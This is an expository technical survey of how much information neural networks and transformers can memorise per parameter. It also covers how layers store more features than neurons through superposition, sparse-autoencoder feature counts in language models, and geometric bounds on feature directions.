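The minimum distance between points lets a short code identify each example. Sontag proved in 1997 that without it, N distinct points can require at least (N − 1)/2 parameters. The condition is mild, since halving the distance adds only one binary digit to each position. When it holds, memorising every set of N points takes only slightly more parameters than shattering a single set.

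A network that memorises its examples may give the right labels only very close to them. In *The Cost of Robustness*, Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) asked how many parameters a network needs if it must also give the right label to every input within some radius of an example. They measured the radius as a fraction of half the distance between the closest two examples with different labels. For a million examples (N = 10⁶) with 100 coordinates each, their construction uses about √N parameters only if this fraction is at most 2 × 10⁻⁸. At a fraction of 0.02 it uses on the order of N parameters, although the known lower bounds don't rule out a construction with fewer.

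Transformers can also memorise the labels of N sequences with about √N parameters. Kajitsuka and Sato (2024) showed this in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* for sequences of T tokens with one label each, as when a language model predicts the next token. In their construction, a feed-forward network turns each token into a number, and a single attention layer averages the numbers over the sequence. The average helps to identify the sequence, and a second feed-forward network looks up the label by the method of Vardi and colleagues. The length T has almost no effect on the number of parameters unless every token needs its own label, in which case there are TN labels to store and the network needs about √(TN) parameters.

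Kajitsuka and Sato showed that memorising one label per sequence requires about √N parameters by using sequences that repeat one token T times. Averaging identical vectors returns the same vector whatever the attention weights are, so the softmax has no effect and the W² bound for ReLU networks applies. Their main result assumes the tokens are already given as vectors. A language model also has to store a vector for each token in its vocabulary, in an embedding table, so the number of parameters may depend on the size of the vocabulary.

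### Why the weights need so many bits

In the example with a million points, the list of labels for one interval is 224 bits long. The list of positions is about 10,000 bits long, because each position takes at least 44 bits. Computers ordinarily store a weight in 16 or 32 bits.

No cleverer design could avoid long weights altogether. By the counting argument at the end of the first section, W parameters of b bits each can produce every yes/no labelling of at most bW examples. If there are C possible labels instead of two, N examples have C^N labellings, and the condition becomes

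$$N \log_2 C \le bW.$$

A thousand parameters can thus memorise a million yes/no labels only if they have at least a thousand bits each on average. Vardi and colleagues proved that this trade-off is nearly exact. For any b up to √N, a network can memorise N examples with about N/b parameters of about b bits each, apart from logarithmic factors. The transformer construction has about √N parameters of about √N bits. In every case the total is about N bits or more, so the √N results reduce the number of weights but not the total information they hold. The logarithmic factors can be large. The network in the example uses about 45 million bits to memorise a million one-bit labels, mostly for positions.

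If the ReLU network from the previous section stores each of its 100 million parameters in 16 bits, its VC dimension is at most 1.6 × 10⁹, about one eleventh of the 1.8 × 10¹⁰ bound for exact real parameters. The bit-extraction network of that size shatters about 1.7 × 10⁹ points, so it needs at least 17 bits per parameter on average.

The 16-bit limit is slightly too high, because some different settings compute the same function. For example, reordering the neurons in a hidden layer doesn't change the function if their connections move with them. But in a network with eleven hidden layers of 3,000 neurons, accounting for such reorderings lowers the limit by only about 330,000 bits.

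### Storing random data

These limits concern the best possible setting of the parameters, which training may never find. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) measures what training achieves by using random sequences as training data. Random sequences have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict its training sequences better than chance only by storing information about them.

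Researchers trained small GPT-2-style transformers, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on sequences of 64 tokens. Each token was drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, so it carried 11 bits and each sequence carried 704. If a model assigns probability p to the correct token, a code based on its predictions needs −log₂ p bits for that token. The number of bits memorised is 704 minus the length of the code for the whole sequence. If a model assigned every correct token a probability of one half, the code would need 64 bits per sequence, and the model would have memorised 640.

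Morris and colleagues trained each model on datasets of increasing size, for a million steps each, and took the largest number of bits it memorised as its capacity. The models memorised small datasets completely, but on larger ones the amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences. Training may not find the best parameters, so such figures are lower bounds on what the architecture could hold.

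Most of these experiments used bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. Repeating them with 32-bit numbers doubled the theoretical limit but raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Ordinary training apparently cannot make much use of the extra digits, which bit extraction relies on. If a network with 100 million parameters also stores 3.6 bits per parameter, it holds 3.6 × 10⁸ bits in total, less than a quarter of the 16-bit limit and about 2% of the bound for real numbers.

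The number of bits stored per parameter varies with where the parameters are. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) applied the same test to LoRA adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights added to a model whose own weights stay frozen. On a model with 2.2 million parameters, the adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 3.95 when all the model's own weights were trainable. Of two adapters with about 37,000 parameters each, the one attached to the attention layers stored 2.03 bits per parameter and the one attached to the feed-forward layers stored 3.06.

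Tan and colleagues also attached an adapter to a frozen model with random weights. It stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because the random model's outputs were so small that no adapter could raise the probability of any token above about 2%. Adding one trainable number that multiplied all the outputs raised storage to 3.23 bits per parameter, slightly more than on a pretrained model. The adapter's capacity therefore does not seem to depend on what the frozen model has learned, and a single badly scaled component can evidently hide most of a network's capacity.

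The measurements also depend on training time. For the same adapters and the fully trainable model, they were 14 to 34% lower after 16,000 steps than after 256,000, and were still rising slowly at 256,000.

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) obtained a much lower figure, about 0.785 bits per parameter. They trained two-layer transformers on four-token inputs, each with one random label, and fitted a straight line to capacity against parameter count. Their architecture, task and training all differ from those of Morris and colleagues, so it is hard to say which accounts for the gap. Training time may explain some of it, because Song and Ye found that memorisation slows sharply as a model fills up. By their fitted formula, a dataset that takes up a tenth of a model's estimated capacity needs about 37 passes through the data, and one that takes up half needs about 3,100.

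Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, measured capacity in examples instead of bits. Their measure, effective model complexity, is the largest number of examples that a given training procedure can fit without error. They trained a network on a small sample and, if it got every label right, retrained it from scratch on a larger sample, continuing until it failed repeatedly. They also checked that each run had reached a minimum of the training error, to rule out failures caused by stopping too early.

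On images with random labels, the networks fitted significantly fewer examples than they had parameters, and the number they fitted grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. The images came in ten classes, so each random label contains about 3.3 bits of information. The networks therefore stored less than 3.3 bits per parameter, which is compatible with the other measurements. With the true labels, convolutional networks (which apply the same small filters all over an image) fitted more examples than they had parameters. A network that has learned to recognise the classes doesn't need to store each label separately, so this result is not evidence of extra storage.

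Effective model complexity also depends on choices that leave the VC dimension unchanged. Networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, which updates the parameters after each small batch of examples, fitted more data than networks trained with updates based on the whole training set. Networks with ReLUs also fitted more than networks with sigmoids, although the known VC bounds for sigmoid networks are far higher.

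### Storing facts

Language models don't usually have to learn random strings. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual information models store, using short biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each biography gave a date and city of birth, a university, a subject, an employer and a place of work. They chose the values at random, except that the employer determined the place of work, so each biography contains about 47.6 bits of information, not counting the name. To estimate how much a model had stored, they added up its prediction errors on the names and values, ignoring the surrounding words. They then calculated the minimum number of bits a model would need to store to be that accurate.

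When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, models with between a million and half a billion parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter at their peak, and none exceeded 2.3. Network shape made little difference. In a dataset of a million people, the information about one person, including about 7 bits for the name, takes up some 27 parameters. When each fact appeared only 100 times, peak capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

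The models had stored more than strings of text. Most of the biographies appeared in many different wordings, and after some further training the models could answer questions about the people in them. This may partly explain why the figure is lower than for random strings, but the two experiments also differ in training and in how bits are counted.

Allen-Zhu and Li also found that rounding the weights of trained models from 16 bits to 8 had a negligible effect on capacity. Rounding to 4 bits reduced it to about 0.7 bits per parameter, even though 4 bits could in principle hold the 2 that were there before. The models evidently spread the information over more digits than it needs. Useless training text also reduced capacity. When it made up seven eighths of the training text and each useful fact was presented 100 times, models stored about a twentieth as much useful information as they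 did without it. Marking the useful text with a special token at the start recovered most of the loss.

For real facts, nobody knows exactly how many bits the training data contain. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, therefore tested whether larger models know more obscure facts. The test had 1,400 questions of graded obscurity, such as when a little-known institution was founded. Across 93 language models with known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count, which explained 91% of the variation. At a given size, newer models did not score detectably better than older ones. This fits the idea that parameters limit factual storage. But it does not show how many bits each parameter can store, and the score predicts a model's size only to within a factor of about three.

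Both papers cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. In Li's data, the total number of parameters predicted factual knowledge better than the number in use. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model with 32 experts stored only about 1.3 times less per parameter than an ordinary one, although it used under 9% of its parameters at a time. Storage capacity therefore seems to depend on all of W.

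### An apparent exception

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues reported in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (October 2026) that the number of facts a transformer can memorise grows exponentially with its width, so the width needed to memorise N facts grows only like log N. A transformer layer's parameter count grows with the square of its width, so on this result the layer needs only about (log N)² parameters. That is far fewer than storage that grows linearly with N would require and, for large enough N, fewer than √N.

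Basareh and colleagues used facts with a subject, a relation and an object, as in (Paris, capital of, France). For n entities and three relations, they drew a random object for every combination of subject and relation, which gives N = 3n facts of log₂ n bits each. Every entity and relation is a single token, so the vocabulary has n + 3 tokens. A one-layer transformer takes the subject and relation as input and must rank the right object first. For 11 values of N between 45 and 49,920, they searched for the smallest width m at which the model got every fact right. They tuned the training settings extensively and showed the model each fact up to 40,000 times.

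The smallest width, averaged over three runs, rose from 3.3 to 19. The best fit was

$$m = 2.756\,\ln(N + 80.6) - 10.09,$$

and a statistical test rejected both a straight line and a power law.

At the largest size there are 16,640 entities, so each fact carries about 14 bits and the whole dataset contains about 700,000 bits. The transformer layer has 12m² + 15m parameters, or 4,617 when m is 19. Storing the whole dataset in them would require 152 bits per parameter. Even at 32 bits each, they could hold only about 148,000 bits, so most of the information must be stored elsewhere.

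The stored information can only be in the embedding table, which has 19 numbers for each of 16,643 tokens. That is 316,217 parameters, nearly 99% of the network. With the table included, the network has 320,834 parameters, more than six for every fact, and they store 2.18 bits each. Basareh and colleagues did the same calculation and found that bits per parameter rise at first and then level off near 2.2.

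| Facts, N | Smallest width, m | All parameters, W | Bits in the dataset | Bits per parameter, without the table | Bits per parameter, with the table | Width predicted from 2.2 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3.3 | 243 | 176 | 1.0 | 0.72 | 1.5 |
| 780 | 9.0 | 3,474 | 6,257 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 7.7 |
| 1,560 | 10.3 | 6,840 | 14,075 | 9.8 | 2.06 | 9.8 |
| 6,240 | 14.3 | 32,537 | 68,780 | 25.7 | 2.11 | 13.8 |
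| 12,480 | 16.0 | 69,920 | 150,039 | 45.3 | 2.15 | 15.6 |
| 49,920 | 19.0 | 320,834 | 699,997 | 151.6 | 2.18 | 18.8 |

The last column gives the width the network would need if every parameter stored exactly 2.2 bits. From 1,560 facts upwards, this prediction is close to the measured width, so in this experiment linear storage predicts logarithmic growth in width. Each new entity adds three facts, which together contain 3 log₂ n bits, and one row of m numbers in the network's table. For the new rows to hold the new facts, m has to grow in proportion to log₂ n. Counting bits therefore accounts for the growth without the comparison that Basareh and colleagues make with the number of nearly perpendicular directions in m-dimensional space, which is exponential in m.

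Another experiment in the same paper supports this reading. It keeps the number of facts at 9,216 and varies the vocabulary. With 9,216 entities and one relation, a width of 6 is enough. With 96 entities and 96 relations, the table has 48 times fewer rows, and the layer needs a width of at least 45 to hold the facts that the table cannot. The whole network shrinks only from about 56,000 parameters to about 34,000, and the dataset also contains less information, because each object is now one of only 96. The network stores 2.2 bits per parameter in the first case and 1.8 in the second.

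The same accounting applies when Basareh and colleagues add layers at a fixed width of 8. The largest dataset the network can memorise grows from 730 facts with one layer to 4,850 with sixteen, which is only about 6.6 times as many facts for sixteen times as many layers. But the table grows with the dataset, and when all parameters are counted, the network stores between 1.9 and 2.4 bits per parameter at every depth they tried.

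The result is less clear for a second architecture, OLMo-3, which needed a width of only 6 to memorise 6,240 facts. This is about 2.7 bits per parameter if the model has separate tables for input and output, and about 5.3 if it has a single shared table, as the GPT-2 model does. Both are well below the counting limit of 16 bits per parameter, but the second would be higher than the other measurements here.

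The paper does show how much such measurements depend on training. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the smallest width grew roughly like N^0.75, so the layer's parameter count grew faster than the number of facts. Earlier studies that tuned little or stopped early may have underestimated capacity for the same reason.

Better training cannot remove the need for parameters, though. If several tokens spelled out each entity, as in ordinary language models, the vocabulary could stay the same size while the number of facts, N, grew. A single layer of width m has about 12m² parameters, so at any fixed precision the width would eventually have to grow at least in proportion to √N. Basareh and colleagues have not tested entities made of several tokens.

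## How can a layer hold more features than it has neurons?

The experiments in the previous section measured what a network stores in its parameters, which stay the same for every input. A layer's activation vector has to represent only the current input. Most features are inactive on any given text, so a layer can use the same dimensions for different groups of features on different texts, as long as a decoder can identify which features are present.

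### Writing and reading features

Suppose a layer of m neurons stores d features. Let f_i be the value of feature i on the current input, which is zero if the feature is inactive, and let w_i be its direction, a list of m numbers. The activation vector is the weighted sum

$$h = f_1w_1 + f_2w_2 + \dots + f_dw_d.$$

The simplest way to read feature i is to take the inner product of h with w_i, which means multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results. If every direction has length 1, the reading is

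$$w_i\cdot h = f_i + \sum_{j\ne i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,f_j.$$

The first term is the value the decoder is meant to recover, and the sum is the interference. Each product w_i · w_j measures how much two directions overlap. It is 0 if they are perpendicular, 1 if they are the same and −1 if they are opposite.

When d is larger than m, some features must overlap. Shi and colleagues give the minimum sum of the squared overlaps as d(d − m)/m, counting each pair twice. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, this is 90,000, or 9 per feature.

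Inactive features cause no interference, because their f_j is zero. Suppose the directions are spread evenly, so that overlaps reach this minimum and are positive about as often as negative. If all 10,000 features had the value 1, the interference in a typical reading would be about √9 = 3, three times the signal. If only 10 features are active, only 10 overlaps contribute, and the typical interference is about 0.09. A decoder that treats any reading above ½ as an active feature would then rarely be wrong.

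### Two features in one dimension

The first section gave an example in which a single number h goes up by 1 when a text is in French and down by 1 when it is about dogs. Shi and colleagues calculate how well this arrangement performs. Suppose each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other, and has the value 1 when active. A ReLU decoder estimates "in French" as ReLU(h) and "about dogs" as ReLU(−h). Both estimates are right unless both features are active, in which case h = 0 and each estimate is too low by 1. This happens with probability p², so the average squared error for each feature is p².

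To judge whether that is small, one can compare it with the feature's variance, p(1 − p), which is the error from always guessing the feature's average. The share of variance that the ReLU decoder explains is

$$1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

This is about 95% at p = 0.05 and 99% at p = 0.01.

A linear decoder, which can only multiply h by a number and add a constant, does much worse. Half of the variance in h comes from the other feature, and the decoder cannot remove that half, so it explains exactly half of each feature's variance however rare the features are. At p = 0.05, its best estimate of "in French" is 0.05 + h/2. That gives 0.55 instead of 1 for a French text on another subject, and −0.45 instead of 0 for an English text about dogs.

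| What the layer stores | How the decoder estimates the features | Total squared error | At p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | Reads it exactly and guesses 0 for the other | p | 0.05 |
| One feature | Reads it exactly and guesses the average for the other | p(1 − p) | 0.0475 |
| Both features | Best linear decoder | p(1 − p) | 0.0475 |
| Both features | ReLU decoder | 2p² | 0.005 |

With a linear decoder, storing both features is no better than dropping one and guessing its average. With a ReLU decoder, storing both at p = 0.05 gives a tenth of the total error of dropping one and guessing 0. Storing both has less error than guessing 0 when p is below ½, and less than guessing the average when p is below ⅓.

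The calculation assumes the features are independent. If they never occur together, as with "entirely in French" and "entirely in German", the ReLU decoder makes no errors. Features that often occur together are poorly suited to opposite directions.

### Three features in a plane

Three directions in a plane can be 120° apart, which gives each pair an overlap of −½. If only one feature is active, with value t, its own reading is t and the other two are −t/2. The ReLU turns the negative readings into zeros, so the decoder recovers all three values exactly.

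If two features are active with value 1, the decoder outputs 1 − ½ = ½ for each, so it identifies the right pair but halves their values. A better decoder could correct this, because no other combination of one or two active features with positive values produces the same point.

If all three features are active with value 1, their directions cancel and h = 0. The activation vector is also 0 when nothing is active, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart. With p = 0.05, all three features are active on only one input in 8,000. The ReLU decoder's total error, including the error from the halved values, is about 0.004. The error would be 0.05 if one feature were dropped, and 0.005 if one feature had its own dimension and the other two shared the second.

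### The toy model

These arrangements are possible, but that does not mean training will find them. Elhage and colleagues tested this with a network small enough to inspect completely. Its inputs are the feature values themselves. Each is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the d values into m numbers, using the weighted sum above, and then estimates each feature as

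$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot h + b_i),$$

where b_i is a bias. The same directions serve for writing and reading. Training adjusts the directions and biases to minimise the squared errors, each multiplied by the importance of its feature.

Without the ReLU, the network keeps the m most important features, gives them perpendicular directions and drops the rest, because in a linear network the interference from storing more features always outweighs the benefit. With the ReLU, the outcome depends on sparsity. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 20 features and 5 dimensions, making each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always active, the network kept the top five, as the linear network does. As features became rarer, it stored more of them by placing features in opposite pairs, starting with the less important ones. At higher sparsity, the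 most important features shared dimensions too. Networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

The reason is clearest for inputs with a single active feature, which make up most of the non-empty inputs when features are very rare. The active feature contributes a positive or negative amount to every other feature's reading, depending on how their directions overlap. The ReLU removes negative contributions, so negative overlaps cause no error here, which explains why the trained networks tend to learn them. A negative bias also removes small positive contributions. It lowers the readings of active features too, but longer directions can offset this.

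The change between arrangements can be abrupt. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension, varying sparsity and the importance of the second feature. The networks either left out the second feature, stored it opposite the first, or gave it the whole dimension, with sharp boundaries between these outcomes. The French-and-dogs example has a similar boundary. If errors on the second feature count I times as much as errors on the first, and I is at most 1, dropping the second feature gives an expected error of Ip and sharing gives (1 + I)p². Sharing gives less error when p is below I/(1 + I), which is 0.5 for equally important features and about 0.09 if the second is a tenth as important. At the boundary, the best arrangement jumps from leaving out the second feature to storing it at full strength opposite the first.

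*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) reports that narrow versions of this model store some features and give the others directions of almost zero length, even though all the features are equally common and important. The number of stored features rises steadily with width until the model stores them all.

### Feature capacity

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure how much of a dimension each feature gets. They define the capacity of feature i as

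$$C_i = \frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^4}{\lVert w_i\rVert^4 + \sum_{j\ne i}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2},$$

where ‖w_i‖ is the length of feature i's direction and the sum runs over all the other features. A feature with a direction perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1, and overlaps reduce it. A feature that the layer doesn't store has a capacity of 0. In the 120° example, C_i = 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔.

Scherlis and colleagues built on the work of Elhage and colleagues, who called the same quantity "dimensionality". Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions at many levels of sparsity. The capacities clustered at a few fractions between 0 and 1, each of which matched a geometric arrangement.

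| Arrangement of directions | Features | Dimensions | Capacity of each feature | Total capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | 3 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 2 |
| Square antiprism (a cube-like solid with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | 3 |

A layer of 30 dimensions can contain many such groups in perpendicular subspaces, so that features in different groups don't interfere. The shapes resemble solutions to the Thomson problem in physics, the problem of how electrons on a sphere arrange themselves as they repel each other. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this geometry was at least partly peculiar to their model. Scherlis and colleagues found support for that suspicion in networks that square each neuron's total instead of applying a ReLU, where the features formed one large group of overlapping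 directions rather than many small shapes.

In every row of the table, the total capacity equals the number of dimensions. Scherlis and colleagues proved that the total can never be larger, however many features there are. We can list each feature's overlaps with all d features, including itself, and rescale each list so that its squares add up to 1. A feature's capacity is the square of its own entry in its list. Each list is a point in d-dimensional space, but since the feature directions lie in m dimensions, the lists lie in a subspace of at most m dimensions. A feature's own entry cannot exceed the length of the shadow that its axis casts on this subspace, and the squared lengths of all d shadows add up to the subspace's dimension. (For instance, if three perpendicular rods of length 1 cast shadows straight onto a flat sheet, the squared lengths of the shadows add up to 2.) The capacities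 therefore sum to at most m.

Ten thousand features in 1,000 dimensions thus have an average capacity of at most 0.1. This does not mean that the layer loses nine tenths of the information about each feature. If features are uncorrelated and equally variable, C_i is the share of feature i's variance that a suitably scaled inner-product reading explains. In the one-dimensional example the capacity of each feature is ½, which matches the linear decoder, but the ReLU decoder explains 95% at p = 0.05. The limit on total capacity therefore restricts linear reading, measured against each feature's variance, and it takes no account of sparsity. (Linear decoders do far better if the standard is a small absolute error on every feature, which is the standard in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* and a subject of the next section.)

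Scherlis and colleagues also worked out how a network should divide its capacity. Extra capacity should go wherever it reduces the error most, so a little more should reduce the error equally for all features that share dimensions. In their squaring model, a feature gets a whole dimension if its importance is above some threshold. Below the threshold, the result depends on kurtosis, a measure of how much of a feature's variation comes from rare large values. If the kurtosis is at most 3, the value for a normal distribution, the network should drop every feature below the threshold. If it is higher, features in an intermediate range of importance share dimensions. For a feature that is zero 95% of the time and otherwise uniform on an interval centred on zero, the kurtosis is 36, and the range extends down to about one seventeenth of the threshold.

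### Neurons that respond to several things

As the rotation example in the first section showed, neurons can respond to several features even if the features' directions don't overlap. Mixed responses can also be part of an ordinary calculation. A network can multiply two numbers x and y by using the identity

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2}{4} - \frac{(x-y)^2}{4}.$$

Neurons that help compute the squares respond to x + y or x − y, so each one responds to both numbers, even though there are only two features and two dimensions.

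People can also easily find patterns in a neuron's responses that reveal little about the network. Shi and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in the language model BERT. The annotators saw a pattern in 80% of these sets, compared with 82% of the sets for random directions in the same layer and 14% of random sets of sentences. What a neuron responds to is therefore weak evidence about which features the network uses, and it doesn't show how many there are.

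### Counting features in language models

Nobody knows a trained language model's features in advance, so researchers have to estimate them. They usually use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to reproduce a layer's activation vectors. It has one hidden layer, usually much wider than the layer under study, and a penalty during training keeps most of its hidden units at zero. Each unit has a direction, and the autoencoder rebuilds the activation vector by adding up the directions of its active units. If the model stores sparse features along overlapping directions, each unit may learn to match one feature.

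The best-known counts come from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which applied this method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in March 2024. Anthropic's researchers trained autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million units. In the largest, 65% of the units never became active in a sample of ten million tokens, which left about 12 million in use. On average, fewer than 300 were active on any token. Anthropic has not published the width of the layer, but *Representational Capacity* (2026) puts it orders of magnitude below the number of features. (Large language models typically have widths in the thousands or tens of thousands.)

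At least some of these units correspond to something the model uses. One was active on code that performs addition. When the researchers forced it to a high value while the model processed a function that multiplies 1 by 2, the model output 3 and an explanation that the function returns a sum. But such tests cover only a small number of the 12 million units.

The number could be too low. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found autoencoder units for only about 60% of them. Units for rare concepts appeared only in large autoencoders, and the trend suggested that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need an autoencoder with about a billion units in use. The researchers had no estimate of the total and thought they were probably orders of magnitude short. But a concept without its own unit may still be present as a combination of other features.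 In the researchers' example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Whether that combination counts as a third feature depends on how "feature" is defined.

The number could also be too high, because it depends on the size of the autoencoder. The smallest autoencoder had one unit for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven. The model might distinguish eleven aspects of the city, but units can also split when there is nothing to distinguish. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with exactly two features, plus noise, in 100 dimensions. A dictionary (a set of directions) with 1,000 randomly constructed entries scored better on the usual training objective than the best dictionary with two.

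In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask (2025) found signs of both problems. Adding units from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one improved the reconstruction, so the smaller one was incomplete. But many of the larger autoencoder's units were combinations of more basic ones. A second autoencoder with only 2,304 units explained 55% of the variance in 49,152 directions from an autoencoder trained on GPT-2, using about four units per direction.

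Curved features cause another kind of overcounting, because an autoencoder may need many units to cover a curve that occupies only a few dimensions. For example, some language models represent the days of the week around a circle. A readable label also doesn't guarantee that a unit matches a real feature. In a test by Korznikov and colleagues, autoencoders scored 0.90 on an automated measure of how well descriptions of units predict when they are active, while autoencoders with directions frozen at random values scored 0.87.

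If the units were the model's own features, repeating the procedure with different random starting values should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tried this on the language model Llama 3 8B with autoencoders of about 131,000 units, and only 30% of the units reappeared. That is still about 39,000 units in a model with 4,096-dimensional activation vectors, though some may be fragments of a single feature. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that reproducible units carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next token. The other units mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. They change from run to run, but together they occupy low-dimensional subspaces that reappear, so many are probably alternative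 descriptions of the same few dimensions rather than additional features.

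## How many features can be read back from one layer?

Feature counts from sparse autoencoders depend on the autoencoder, so we can't use them to determine how many features a layer holds. Geometry can at least limit how many it could hold. Some results concern how far apart d directions can be in m dimensions, and they allow d to be enormous. The limits are much stricter if a decoder must also recover feature values from a sum of those directions.

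### How far apart directions can be

The previous section gave the smallest possible sum of squared overlaps for d directions of length 1, which is d(d − m)/m. The sum covers d(d − 1) ordered pairs, so the average squared overlap is at least (d − m)/(m(d − 1)). The largest overlap cannot be smaller than the average, which gives the Welch bound:

$$\max_{i\ne j}|w_i\cdot w_j| \ge \sqrt{\frac{d-m}{m(d-1)}}.$$

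For 16,000 features in 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model, some pair must overlap by at least 0.035.

Adding features hardly changes the bound, which always stays below 1/√m, or 0.036 for m = 768. It therefore doesn't limit the number of features if the layer can tolerate overlaps of 0.04. The bound may also be unattainable. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) explains that only a set of directions that all overlap equally can meet it, and such a set has at most m(m + 1)/2 members, or 295,296 here.

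Random directions show how many are certain to fit. Let a coin flip decide whether each entry of each direction is +1/√m or −1/√m. The overlap of two directions is then an average of m random signs. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on such averages, its size exceeds ε with probability at most 2e^(−mε²/2). There are fewer than d²/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair exceeds ε is less than d²e^(−mε²/2). This is no more than 1 if

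$$d \le e^{m\varepsilon^2/4},$$

so at least one choice of d directions keeps every overlap within ε. With a tenth as many directions, at least 99% of random draws succeed.

The number grows exponentially with the width, but it is just as sensitive to the square of the tolerance.

| Width, m | Largest overlap allowed, ε | Directions guaranteed to fit |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.1 | 7 |
| 768 | 0.3 | 3 × 10⁷ |
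| 12,288 | 0.1 | 2 × 10¹³ |

The guarantee in the first row is useless, since 768 perpendicular directions fit without any overlap. For 16,000 directions in 768 dimensions, the formula gives a largest overlap of about 0.22, roughly six times the Welch bound. The largest overlap in the best arrangement lies between these two values.

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma (1984) generalizes this result. It states that for any d points, in a space of any dimension, some linear map takes them into a space of order (log d)/ε² dimensions while changing every squared distance by at most a fraction ε. Alexander Guha's *Representational Capacity* applies the lemma to features. It starts with a space of d dimensions in which every feature has its own perpendicular direction, then applies the map. The map nearly preserves lengths and distances, so it also nearly preserves inner products, which can be calculated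 from them. The perpendicular directions therefore remain almost perpendicular. A theorem by Noga Alon shows that the lemma is close to the best possible, because keeping the inner product of every pair of directions within ε of zero takes at least on the order of (log d)/(ε² log(1/ε)) dimensions.

### Why separated directions are not enough

These results limit the overlap between each pair of directions, but an activation vector is a sum of several directions. Even the three directions 120° apart in the previous section cancel when all three features are active.

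In larger spaces, the usual problem is that interference from several active features adds up. If every overlap is at most ε, k active features can add as much as kε to the reading of an inactive one. For the 2 × 10¹³ directions in the last row of the table, where ε = 0.1, five active features could produce interference of ½, and ten could produce as much interference as the signal itself.

Spreading the directions out further helps only up to a point, because when d is much larger than m, the Welch bound keeps the largest overlap above about 1/√m. Adding up worst-case overlaps therefore cannot guarantee interference below ½ for more than about ½√m active features, or 55 at a width of 12,288. Shi and colleagues point out that this limit applies to the argument, not necessarily to the layer. A better argument or decoder might raise it.

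### Decoders that search for a sparse answer

Compressed sensing, which Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg, Terence Tao and David Donoho developed in the mid-2000s, uses a better decoder. If the decoder knows the directions, a width of order k log(d/k) is enough to recover exactly any list of d feature values with at most k nonzero entries. The method, called basis pursuit, picks the list whose absolute values have the smallest sum from all those that would produce the observed activation vector.

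The three directions at 120° sum to zero, so different feature values can produce the same vector. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, then h = w₁, but the values (1 + t, t, t) produce this vector for any number t. Their absolute values have the smallest sum when t = 0, so the decoder correctly returns (1, 0, 0). If the first two features are active, each with value 1, then h = w₁ + w₂ = −w₃. The decoder now incorrectly returns (0, 0, −1), whose absolute values sum to 1, instead of (1, 1, 0), whose absolute values sum to 2. Two dimensions are therefore too few to recover two active features when values can be negative.

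With enough dimensions, different sparse lists of feature values produce different activation vectors. This is guaranteed if the feature directions satisfy the restricted isometry property, which means that the map from feature values to activations roughly preserves the length of every sparse list. Two different lists with k active features each differ in at most 2k entries, so their difference is also sparse. If the map roughly preserves the length of that difference, the two lists cannot produce the same activation vector. Suitable random directions satisfy the condition at a width of order k log(d/k), which is roughly the logarithm of the number of possible patterns of k active features among d.

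### One fixed linear map

Each neuron in a network's next layer starts from a fixed weighted sum of the activations, so the layer does not run basis pursuit. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng therefore separate two claims that researchers have often treated as one. Linear representation means the activation vector is the weighted sum of directions described in the previous section. Linear access means every feature also has a fixed reading vector, v_i, whose inner product with the activation vector is within ε of the feature's value. This must hold for every input with at most k active features and feature values between −1 and 1.

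*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for single features. A feature is in linear superposition if a linear decoder can recover it, and in nonlinear superposition if only a nonlinear decoder can.

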